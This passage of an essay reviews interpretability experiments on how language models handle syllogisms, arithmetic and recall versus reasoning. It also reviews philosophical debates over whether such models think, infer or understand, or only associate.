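Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. Some syllogisms had true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." Others had a false premise, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Disabling the circuit lowered performance on both kinds, so the model was still using it. Keeping only the circuit's heads restored much of the performance when the premises were true, but not when one was false.

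They attribute this to world knowledge in other heads, which contaminates the formal procedure. To test this, they changed only the subject of the syllogism, such as "pilots", which should not affect whether the model prefers "blond" to "people". When the terms were letters, changing the subject made almost no difference on average. When they were words, the gap between the two scores shrank by an average of 0.66, although the effect varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

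The subject test is good evidence that particular words affect the result. It's less clear that the other heads only interfere. If they did, disabling them should have made the model better at syllogisms with false premises, but it didn't. Some of those heads probably help the model process meaningful words, whether or not the premises are true.

Newer small models showed less of this effect. Llama 3.2 1B solved 100% of the syllogisms that used letters, 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B solved 100%, 99% and 90%. Llama's activations followed a pattern similar to GPT-2's, but Qwen suppressed the repeated term at the final position. The procedure therefore appears to be shared across subjects, but models run it alongside components that respond to the subject.

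### Addition as a collection of rules

A model could do arithmetic by following the general procedure children learn at school or by memorising a large number of sums. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four models did neither. The paper studied Llama 3 8B most closely, using short prompts such as "226 - 68 =".

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers are needed for nearly full performance. Each neuron typically responds to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range.

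None of these rules determines the answer alone. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results ending in 8. Together they favour 158, 168 and 178 most, and a few more rules can single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules add up in no particular order.

They tested the explanation by disabling all the neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy on calculations that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than it fell on other calculations. Several other rules also applied to each calculation, which partly explains why accuracy didn't fall further. Disabling neurons from many of the rules that applied to a calculation reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number from rules that didn't apply.

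The calculations that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. The mistakes therefore did not come from a shortage of rules, and a reliable algorithm would not fail in this way.

This could explain why Mueller and colleagues found only a 65% match when they looked for the carried one in Llama 3.1 8B. A model that combines rules about size and remainders does not need to carry. However, these models read any number up to a limit (1,000 in Llama 3) as one token. The school method works on single digits, so a model that reads each digit separately might well learn it.

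### Two routes to 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a more organised version of the same idea when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the two routes give 95.

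The method works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true answer, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. An estimate of 92, for example, is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. The last-digit route needs a table of 10 × 10 = 100 entries, whereas memorising every sum of two numbers below 100 would take 10,000. The school method also relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, but it carries a one where Claude makes an estimate. When asked how it adds, Claude nevertheless describes the school method.

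The last-digit feature was also active in text that contained no sum. Claude used the feature for adding 6 and 9 when it predicted the year in some journal citations. If a journal's first volume appeared in 1960, for example, volume 36 appeared in 1995, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature was also active in tables of astronomical observations, where the model had to work out a time. A memorised link from "36 + 59" to "95" could not help in either case.

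Addition therefore doesn't fit a division between a fact store and a separate reasoning mechanism. The model has memorised the entries in the last-digit table, but it can apply them in any subject and combine them with an estimate. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied may work in much the same way, since some of them also respond to the approximate size of a result. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't establish whether Llama's rules are as unordered as the word "bag" suggests, or how either model would handle much longer numbers.

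### A single direction for reasoning

Other researchers have looked for a general difference between recall and reasoning instead of studying one task. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the residual stream at the last word of many questions. At each layer, they subtracted the average for questions that mainly need memory from the average for those that mainly need reasoning:

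**r** = average of **h** over reasoning questions − average of **h** over memory questions

To steer a model, they added a multiple of this direction to its activations:

**h**<sub>new</sub> = **h** + α**r**

A positive α moves the model towards its usual state on reasoning questions, and a negative α moves it towards its usual state on memory questions. The researchers used positive values for reasoning tests and negative values for memory tests, and tuned α on separate questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering for two of their four models.

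| Test | Type | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, memory questions | Memory | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 |
| PopQA (facts) | Memory | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| C-Eval, humanities (in Chinese) | Memory | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning questions | Reasoning | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | Reasoning | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
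| MGSM (maths in several languages) | Reasoning | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 |

The direction clearly affects performance, but it's hard to say what it represents, because a difference between two averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of questions. Two of the reasoning sets are maths problems full of numbers, while PopQA asks short questions about named people and things. Hong and colleagues point out that the direction separates the two types across subjects, languages and question formats, which makes it less likely that superficial wording explains the difference. The direction could still reflect whether a question involves calculation.

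The labels are also debatable. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question for how much reasoning it needed, and questions above 0.5 went into the reasoning set. Hong and colleagues treat as a memory question one about how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. Llama 3 8B first answered that the speed would be a quarter as high. When steered towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed would not change, because it doesn't depend on frequency. The model could have reached that answer by recalling a physics fact or by reasoning briefly from one.

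This question came from a set of 184 that the model had answered incorrectly and whose activations were on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. Steering raised accuracy on the set from 0% to 21%. However, accuracy could only rise from 0%, and guessing randomly among up to ten options would get roughly 10% right.

Comparing GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic is more informative because both tests contain the same kind of question. GSM-Symbolic has 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with the numbers and other details changed. Steering away from reasoning lowered accuracy on the new versions more than on the originals, as one would expect if the models had memorised some of the originals. This suggests that the direction affects how much a model relies on memory. But it could do so even if the same components handled both recall and reasoning, so the result isn't evidence that the two use separate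 components.

### A double dissociation on 60 questions

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) reported a double dissociation in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They gave 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions to Qwen 2.5 7B, then disabled the parts of the model whose activity differed between the two sets.

| Parts disabled | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
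|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Control parts | −2% | −2% |

With only 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, a 15% drop is four or five questions. One recall question is "What is the capital of France?" Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model could easily answer that from memory too. Other reasoning questions are puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which the model has to infer the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. These are much better tests of reasoning, but they differ from a question about a capital city in much more than the mental process they require.

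Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly handle recall and later layers mainly handle reasoning. However, when they checked which layers were consistently associated with one type of question, the pattern in the earliest layers was close to the opposite. The reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, while the recall layers included most of those from 3 to 15, as well as 17, 19 and 25.

The experiment mostly shows that the model processes two sets of questions differently. A stronger version would use the same invented people and places in both sets. The model would learn some facts in training and read others in the prompt, and each question would require either one fact or a conclusion drawn from two. If disabling different parts of the model still produced opposite effects, the wording of the questions could not explain them.

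### Removing what few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated a model's parameters without first deciding which tasks count as reasoning. Their method uses the curvature of the model's loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and its curvature is how sharply it rises when the parameters change slightly in a particular direction.

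Earlier research found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because reciting an exact passage requires precise parameter values. But each passage depends on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and 0 for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1. A direction that serves a single memorised passage is therefore almost flat on average, with much lower curvature than one that many texts share.

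Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. They divided each matrix of parameters into components, each of which links one pattern in the matrix's input to one pattern in its output. The estimated curvature of a component is the product of two numbers:

curvature<sub>ij</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub> × μ<sub>j</sub>

Here μ<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly input pattern j occurs in the text, and λ<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in output pattern i. The researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 20. Keeping 60% of the curvature then means keeping only the first component.

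They applied a 60% threshold to MLP parameters in three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B. The edited model still wrote fluently but predicted ordinary text somewhat less well. The table gives its accuracy on selected tasks.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages from the training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting memorised historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
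| Trivia with a relevant source in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Following directions | 70.8% | 62.4% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The trivia results are probably the best evidence here for a difference between memory and other abilities. On questions from the same benchmark, the model lost 13 percentage points when it had to remember the answer but only 4 when it could read it.

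The arithmetic results show that the edit removes more than stored facts. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original until the final sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. This error fits Nikankin and colleagues' account, because a neuron that helps with only a narrow range of sums would have a low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues allow for another explanation, that the removed directions contain a precise and sophisticated method that few texts require.

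Frequency also affected which facts the model could still recall. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% from its original level. Both kinds of fact require memory, so the method separates widely used directions from rarely used ones. Memorised passages rely mostly on the rarely used directions, but so do rare facts and perhaps general procedures that few texts require.

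Logic may also be less resilient than some of these results suggest. On puzzles about tracking objects that people swap, the original model scored 34.8% with three objects and 15.2% with seven, both close to guessing, so damaging this skill could not lower the scores much. In an example of improved logic given by Merullo and colleagues, the edited model correctly judges an expression to be false, but it wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true along the way. The mistake happens not to affect the answer.

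### Memorised wrong answers

When a model memorises an answer, it might stop using its general procedure for that question, or it might still run it. Ordinary questions can't distinguish these possibilities, because both give the same answer. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by including some wrong answers in the training data for small transformers. One model learned 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, of which 5% had a random answer with every digit wrong. For instance, the training data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

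The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong labels. After about 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, even though it had never seen those answers. It began to memorise the wrong labels about 1,000 steps later. By the end of training, it reproduced them almost perfectly and still answered new sums correctly. In Wang and colleagues' grokking experiments, memorisation came first, so the order evidently depends on the task and the data.

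Du and colleagues then looked for the first digit of the answer in the trained model's activations. For sums with memorised wrong answers, they could read the correct digit about 50% of the time after the third of four layers, and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. By the final layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The model apparently still did the addition, then replaced the result with the memorised answer near the end.

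A second model learned two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" If Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, the correct answer is Helen, but the training data sometimes named a random person instead. When the researchers removed the information about the bridge entity (here, Drew) from the activations, the model got worse at producing these memorised wrong answers, even though a direct link from question to answer would not need that information. The damage was greater on new questions that the model had to work out.

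The circuit for memorised answers contained most of the circuit for correct reasoning and some extra connections. Li and Subramani's comparison of unrelated tasks showed that such overlap is weak evidence by itself, but removing the bridge entity tests the connection directly. Disabling important attention heads in the two-hop model also hurt correct reasoning more than memorised answers. Du and colleagues conclude that the model spreads a memorised answer over several words and intermediate results, so losing one of them does limited harm.

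In the addition model, the researchers traced the change to individual neurons. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. One neuron was normally active for sums including those between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorised the wrong answer, the neuron's activation on this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, although its overall pattern was nearly the same. When the researchers replaced the later layers' MLP activations with those from the earlier version of the model, the model largely lost the memorised answers but still got new sums right.

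This is the clearest case of memory and a general procedure using the same components. The models store the memorised answers as small exceptions within the components that do addition. However, the models were tiny and had to memorise only a small share of wrong answers. A large model trained on a famous quotation thousands of times may store it quite differently, and Merullo and colleagues removed most recitation from OLMo with much less damage to other abilities.

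### Removing the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the evidence from a large commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers removed most of the model's J-space, the part of its activations that a few J-lens word directions can express. At each word position, they set the activation along the ten most active J-lens directions to zero. They left out directions for the model's ten most likely next words, to avoid deleting an answer it was about to write. They repeated this over small, medium and large ranges of layers.

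Removal over the largest range reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but had much less effect on the model's predictions of ordinary text. The researchers then tested fourteen tasks, including maths problems with and without written steps.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even with the largest range | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
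| Fell well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, with its J-space intact | Two-hop questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summarising, writing sonnets, trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Much smaller loss with written steps than without | Maths word problems (GSM8K) |

The two-hop and maths results fit the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results. When the model writes out each step, it can read the result from its own text and has less to keep in its activations. By contrast, after Merullo and colleagues' edit, OLMo lost a third of its accuracy on the same kind of maths problem even when it wrote out its steps, as we would expect if the edit had damaged its ability to add.

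The trivia result doesn't fit a simple split between memory and reasoning. Answering trivia questions mainly requires recall, yet the model got worse at it, as it did at translation and analogies. It could still do MMLU, which also requires knowledge. One difference is that MMLU lists the possible answers, so the model only has to recognise the right one and give its letter, whereas a trivia question requires it to produce the name. The tasks the model could still do all require it to classify, compare or copy something, and most of those it failed require it to produce content that isn't in the prompt.

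The loss in trivia has other possible explanations. Some trivia questions describe their subject through a clue, which makes them two-hop questions. The model may also retrieve a name several words before writing it, when the name might not be among the ten most likely next words, so the removal could delete the answer itself. Asking one-fact questions about the same subjects, with and without a list of options, would help separate these explanations. Merullo and colleagues' edit also reduced performance on trivia answered from memory, while sparing most logic tasks. Damage to either rarely used parameters or the J-space can evidently impair recall, so neither method isolates a memory component.

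The tasks a model can still do without the J-space aren't all memorised either. In a related experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it read a question about the passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish and detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results were similar across eight passages. Continuing an unfamiliar text requires a procedure that works on new sentences, but of these tasks, only naming an author, which requires a memorised fact, depended on the J-space.

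## Could language models be thinking only by association?

Experiments can show which parts of a model an answer depends on, but philosophers still disagree about whether anything a model does counts as thinking. Some argue that models don't think at all. Others allow that they might, but only by association, as when one idea brings another to mind.

### The argument from rationality

*Why ChatGPT doesn't think* (Stoljar and Zhang, 2024) argues that thinkers are by nature rational, so if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational. But the paper also argues that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. If both claims are true, ChatGPT doesn't think.

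Stoljar and Zhang use "rational" to mean that most of a thinker's inferences are correct. An inference is correct if its premises entail the conclusion or count as evidence for it. They think ChatGPT would fail this standard because its premises would be about patterns of words. Going from "the word 'Austin' usually follows 'the capital of Texas is'" to "Austin is the capital of Texas" would confuse a word with a city. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be correct, but it would be reasoning only about words. One weakness of this argument is that people who write about Texas mostly know its capital, so what they write is some evidence about Texas.

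In support of the first claim, they describe someone whose evidence never supports any of their conclusions, and suggest we would do better to assume this person isn't a thinker. But this example is too extreme to establish the claim. A system whose inferences are correct a third of the time isn't rational by their definition either, yet its evidence sometimes supports its conclusions.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first claim outright. An irrational model would be making incorrect inferences, but those are still inferences, and making inferences is a way of thinking. They argue that the main theories of inference agree on this. Someone can take a bad premise to support a conclusion, just as someone can see a straight stick as bent and still be seeing the stick. A mind could also have a faulty rule built into it, such as one that goes from "if P then Q" and "Q" to "P".

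Stoljar and Zhang could answer that if a system is never right, nothing shows that its steps are inferences. The best response is that a system that made the same logical mistake about every subject, including invented ones, would be following a rule, though a faulty one. Its errors would look quite different from random ones.

A thinker might also be arational, taking mental steps that are neither good nor bad reasoning. For example, the word "unscrupulous" may make someone think of lawyers without concluding anything about them. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think, all their thinking is like this.

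### Extinction and counterconditioning

Their argument relies on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test for associations. Associations weaken through extinction or counterconditioning but don't respond to reasons. In extinction, a dog that has learned to salivate at a bell eventually stops if the bell keeps ringing without food. In counterconditioning, someone who associates ducks with something pleasant repeatedly encounters them alongside something unpleasant, which weakens the association.

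The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* (revised by Mandelbaum and Millière, 2025) uses the example of a person who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, to show that reasons don't break associations. The smell will still make them feel sick even if they learn that someone had poisoned the fish. Similarly, offering someone $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper won't work.

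Gottlieb and colleagues turn this into an argument with two premises:

1. If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a mental step, and reasons can't, the step is probably associative.
2. Only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change the mental steps that language models make.

These steps are therefore probably associative. The argument assumes, for the sake of discussion, that models have mental states. The word "directly" excludes interventions such as brain surgery, which could disrupt an inference as easily as an association. Gottlieb and colleagues defend the second premise by going through four ways of changing what a model does.

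| Method | Example | How they classify it |
|---|---|---|
| More training on text | A model has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It then trains on Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", and stops predicting it. | Extinction |
| Fine-tuning on human ratings | Raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question" until the model stops producing it. | Counterconditioning |
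| Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random | A model that always answered "France" when asked where Paris is starts to vary its answers. | Indirect, like an electrode that makes someone think of food whenever they try to solve an equation |
| Chatting | A user tells the model that Baltimore is not in Texas. | Not a change by reasons |

### Can a prompt give a model a reason?

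Gottlieb and colleagues admit that conversation is the hardest case to explain by association. If a prompt shows that 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 5 and 3 becomes 7, a model can work out that 4 becomes 9. They grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning, but point out that a model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so it's a little forced to say that the conversation changes the model.

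The main objection from Gottlieb and colleagues concerns what it takes to act for a reason. Good health is a reason to eat vegetables, but someone who eats them only to please their parents isn't acting for that reason. Similarly, the message about Baltimore gives the model a good reason to stop treating Baltimore as the capital of Texas, but the model can act for that reason only if it believes the message. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that beliefs are lasting states, which a model would have to store in its parameters. Since the parameters don't change during a conversation, the model can't acquire the belief.

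The step from beliefs to parameters is the weakest part of the argument. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. Someone who could no longer form lasting memories could still hear that their train now leaves from platform 4 and walk there for that reason. A model's activations can hold such temporary information. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped binding IDs in a model's activations, the model answered as if Alice lived in Thailand instead of France, although its parameters had not changed. The swapped activations guided its answer in the way that a belief about Alice would.

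They also consider a less demanding idea, that a prompt might influence a model rationally by directing its attention. In reply, they use the philosopher Susanna Siegel's account, in which attention can be rationally criticised only if an inference's conclusion controls it. For example, an employer might infer something from a prejudice and then look only at certain parts of a CV. To apply this account to a model, we would already have to know whether the model makes inferences.

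That may be correct, but the second premise requires that reasons can't change a model's steps. If we can't tell whether chatting works through reasons, we can't tell whether that premise is true.

### When a premise in the prompt changes

A model may change its answer when a premise changes without responding to reasons. If a prompt mentions Norway instead of Portugal, the new word could bring up Oslo by association. A better test keeps the words and changes how they fit together:

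- Every dax is a wug. Oleg is a dax.
- Every wug is a dax. Oleg is a dax.

Only the first pair of premises supports the conclusion that Oleg is a wug. If a model draws that conclusion from the first pair but not from the second, whichever invented words are used, it is responding to what the premises support. Associations between words could hardly produce this pattern.

Psychologists have used a related test on people. In one experiment that Mandelbaum and Millière describe, participants read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it. When they learned that he was saving people from a fire, their attitude towards him immediately changed from negative to positive. Researchers take this as evidence that the attitude wasn't a mere association, since an association should change only gradually. A model that reversed its judgement after reading the same explanation would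 also pass this test.

One difference is that a person's new attitude can last, while the model's old judgement returns in the next conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues could say that the prompt leaves the stored step intact and only changes the model's starting point. This is true, but it is also true of many human inferences. Someone who hears that a bird is a penguin stops concluding that it can fly, but will still draw that conclusion about the next sparrow. If this person is responding to a reason, then responding to a reason doesn't require a permanent change.

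In experiments, the same sort of system apparently makes some steps that look associative and others that don't. In the riddle experiment, most models kept giving clever answers after the researchers had removed the trick, much as nausea can persist after someone learns that poison caused it. In the ABA and ABB patterns, however, rearranging the same kinds of arbitrary tokens reliably changed the answer.

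*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that to know something, a person must believe it because of their evidence. Philosophers call this link between belief and evidence the basing relation. A student who ignores the teacher's explanation and happens to give the right answer doesn't know it. The paper argues that language models systematically lack this relation, because they sometimes act correctly while giving a faulty explanation, or diagnose a problem correctly and then fail to fix it.

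These mismatches are good evidence that the stated explanation wasn't the basis for the action. The action could still have had another basis inside the model. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues replaced spider with ant, the model's answer changed, so the original answer depended on the spider. Such dependence is part of what basing requires, but it doesn't show that the model treated the animal as a reason for the answer.

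### Does the way a model learned settle what it learned?

Associative learning can produce something other than an association, such as a rule. Suppose a father always makes dinner as soon as he comes home. Mandelbaum and Millière point out that his child might associate his arrival with dinner, or might learn the rule that if daddy is home, dinner will come soon. The same experience could produce either, but only the rule would let the child infer from the absence of dinner that daddy isn't home.

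Even in people, conditioning may be an unreliable sign of association. The psychologist Jan De Houwer and others argue that learning that looks associative consists of forming and testing hypotheses. If they are right, extinction could work by giving someone evidence that the bell no longer predicts food.

In Li and Webb's small networks, the same training procedure produced an abstract rule when the data were varied and a shortcut when they were not. More training could change either network, so Gottlieb and colleagues' test would classify both as associative and miss the difference it is supposed to detect.

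Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that models only appear to perform abduction, or reasoning to a plausible explanation of the evidence. They say this is because models generate text from learned associations and were trained on human writing that contains reasoning. This argument has a similar problem. People also learn to argue partly from other people's arguments, and the source of an ability doesn't show how it works.

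### The evidence against variable binding

Gottlieb and colleagues also mention evidence that transformers don't use variable binding, the ability to link a symbol such as *x* to a particular value. Their main argument doesn't depend on this, but it would matter for theories on which inference requires sentence-like thoughts. They cite *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022), which reaches a more cautious conclusion than their summary suggests.

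Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues tested only T5, an older transformer. The tasks included copying or reversing a sequence, and detecting whether it was a palindrome or contained a repetition. In one version, each class of example had its own vocabulary during training, and the researchers swapped the vocabularies for the test, so a model that had learned to classify examples by their vocabulary would give the wrong answer. T5 did much worse on this version than when the test used new words. When the researchers added a few examples with swapped vocabularies to the training data (1–10%), T5 succeeded at the other tasks but still failed to detect repetitions.

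This is a real failure, but one model's failure doesn't show that transformers in general lack the ability. Yang and colleagues later found heads in Llama 3.1 70B that detect which arbitrary tokens in a pattern are the same, which is a closely related skill. Li and Webb's results also suggest that training on separate vocabularies encourages shortcuts, so the training data may explain part of T5's difficulty.

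Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues were just as sceptical of positive results. When a model succeeds at a task that fits a rule, this shows that it has learned the rule only if it would have failed otherwise, and researchers rarely know whether it would have. For example, a model may respond alike to many words because their embeddings are similar. They called the earlier results "fundamentally inconclusive" for this reason. Activation patching and probes tested on unrelated tokens don't fully remove the problem, but they provide evidence that test scores alone could not.

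They also suggest that a transformer could be the processor in a larger symbolic system, with the text as its external memory. This fits their finding that T5 generalised better when it wrote out a sequence than when it classified one. A model might then reason by writing and rereading text, without being a symbolic system itself.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) treats variable binding as an ability that may develop during training. It uses short, Python-like programs in which a model has to find a variable's value. Some critics of neural networks say that a network with this ability would merely be implementing a traditional symbolic system. That objection does not support the view that models only associate. Mandelbaum and Millière note that many supporters of symbolic theories think the human brain is itself an associative network that implements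 a symbolic mind.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a positive case. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected, and distinguish three tiers:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.
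- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, and may include keeping track of facts as they change.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a general principle, which the model implements in a compact circuit.

Their main example of the second tier is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A single move can flip several discs, so the list doesn't directly show which player holds a square. Probes could still read the state of all 64 squares from the activations almost perfectly. When researchers altered a disc in the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. The model updates this record of the board after every move while its parameters stay fixed, which counts against the claim that a model can take in new information only by changing its parameters. The results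 also suggest that a model trained on sequences can represent more than the sequences themselves, though a board game is a very limited setting.

The third tier's example is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers on a loop of 113, where 55 + 71 makes 13 because 126 is 113 more than 13. As in Wang and colleagues' grokking experiments, the network memorised its training examples first. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

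The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles, as if on a clock with 113 hours. To add *a* and *b*, it combines their angles and scores each possible answer *c* roughly as follows:

score(*c*) = sum over frequencies *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113)

The frequency *k* is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as the number goes from 0 to 113. The correct answer gets the maximum score of 1 at every frequency. The network used five frequencies, but two made-up ones are enough to show why it needs more than one. For 55 + 71:

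| Possible answer | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 (rounded up) | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

The low frequency barely distinguishes 13 from 14, and the high frequency barely distinguishes 13 from 30. Together they favour 13.

This change is hard to describe as extinction, which requires one item to appear without the other. Each training sum appeared with its correct answer throughout, yet the network replaced its memorised answers with a procedure. A penalty on large parameters helped remove the memorised answers, but it didn't target any particular sum. Gottlieb and colleagues could call this penalty an indirect influence, like temperature. Training would then involve more than conditioning, so the second premise would cover only part of it.

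The circuit isn't obviously an inference either. Its intermediate states are angles, which lack the sentence-like parts that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require for inference. It also works for only one kind of sum. Beckmann and Queloz claim only that it shows understanding, because it unites many facts under one principle. They call this understanding crystallised because it became fixed in training, and distinguish it from the fluid understanding needed to discover a new principle from a prompt.

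Beckmann and Queloz don't think that models generally work this neatly. They compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough. We can't tell from good results which mechanisms produced them, so Beckmann and Queloz think that models deserve less trust than people, who can override a shortcut in favour of a more unified explanation. This contrast may be a little too sharp, because the features that make Claude refuse questions about unfamiliar names also override other mechanisms, though Beckmann and Queloz regard such features as scattered and isolated checks.

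### The Markov-kernel objection

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects to calling what language models do "reasoning". Standard definitions describe reasoning as logical, systematic thinking. Højer argues that a language model is an implicit Markov kernel, a function that takes a limited stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Training fits these probabilities to existing text without enforcing any logic. Apparent reasoning therefore reflects regularities in the text and isn't guaranteed to be consistent.

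Højer proposes two ways to measure consistency. Let κ(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives to the continuation *y* after the text *x*. For a change *t* that preserves the logic, such as reversing the order of the premises, the model's probabilities should stay about the same:

distance between κ(· | *x*) and κ(· | *t*(*x*)) ≤ ε

For a rule of inference that leads from *x* to *y*, the model should give the conclusion a high probability:

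κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ

For example, suppose a model gives the correct conclusion a probability of 95% and the only alternative 5%, and swapping the premises changes these to 90% and 10%. The distance is half the sum of the two differences, so ε must be at least 0.05. To cover both versions, δ must be at least 0.10. Perfect consistency would make both ε and δ zero.

These measures are useful, but describing a model as a Markov kernel doesn't rule out reasoning. A program that read a limited piece of text, constructed a logical proof and printed the next word of the proof would also be a Markov kernel. So would Block's lookup table, if its programmers limited how much of the conversation it could read. Describing a system this way means only that the recent text determines the probabilities of its output, however the system computes them.

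A more serious point is that language models aren't guaranteed to be consistent, but people aren't either. Højer cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's principle that a rational decision should not depend on irrelevant changes in how a choice is presented, and their experiments famously showed how often people violate it. Requiring guaranteed consistency would therefore rule out human reasoning too. If reasoning requires only a high degree of consistency, whether models reason depends partly on how consistent tests show them to be.

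### Facts and definitions

Højer could agree with Beckmann and Queloz about every component of the network that adds on a loop, and still call the result a regularity in a Markov kernel while they called it principled understanding. No further experiment on that network would settle this, because they disagree about what the words should mean. Whether temporary activations can be beliefs is also largely a matter of definition. Højer suggests replacing "reasoning" with "inference", in its statistical sense, but this would probably add to the confusion because philosophers use "inference" for the process in dispute.

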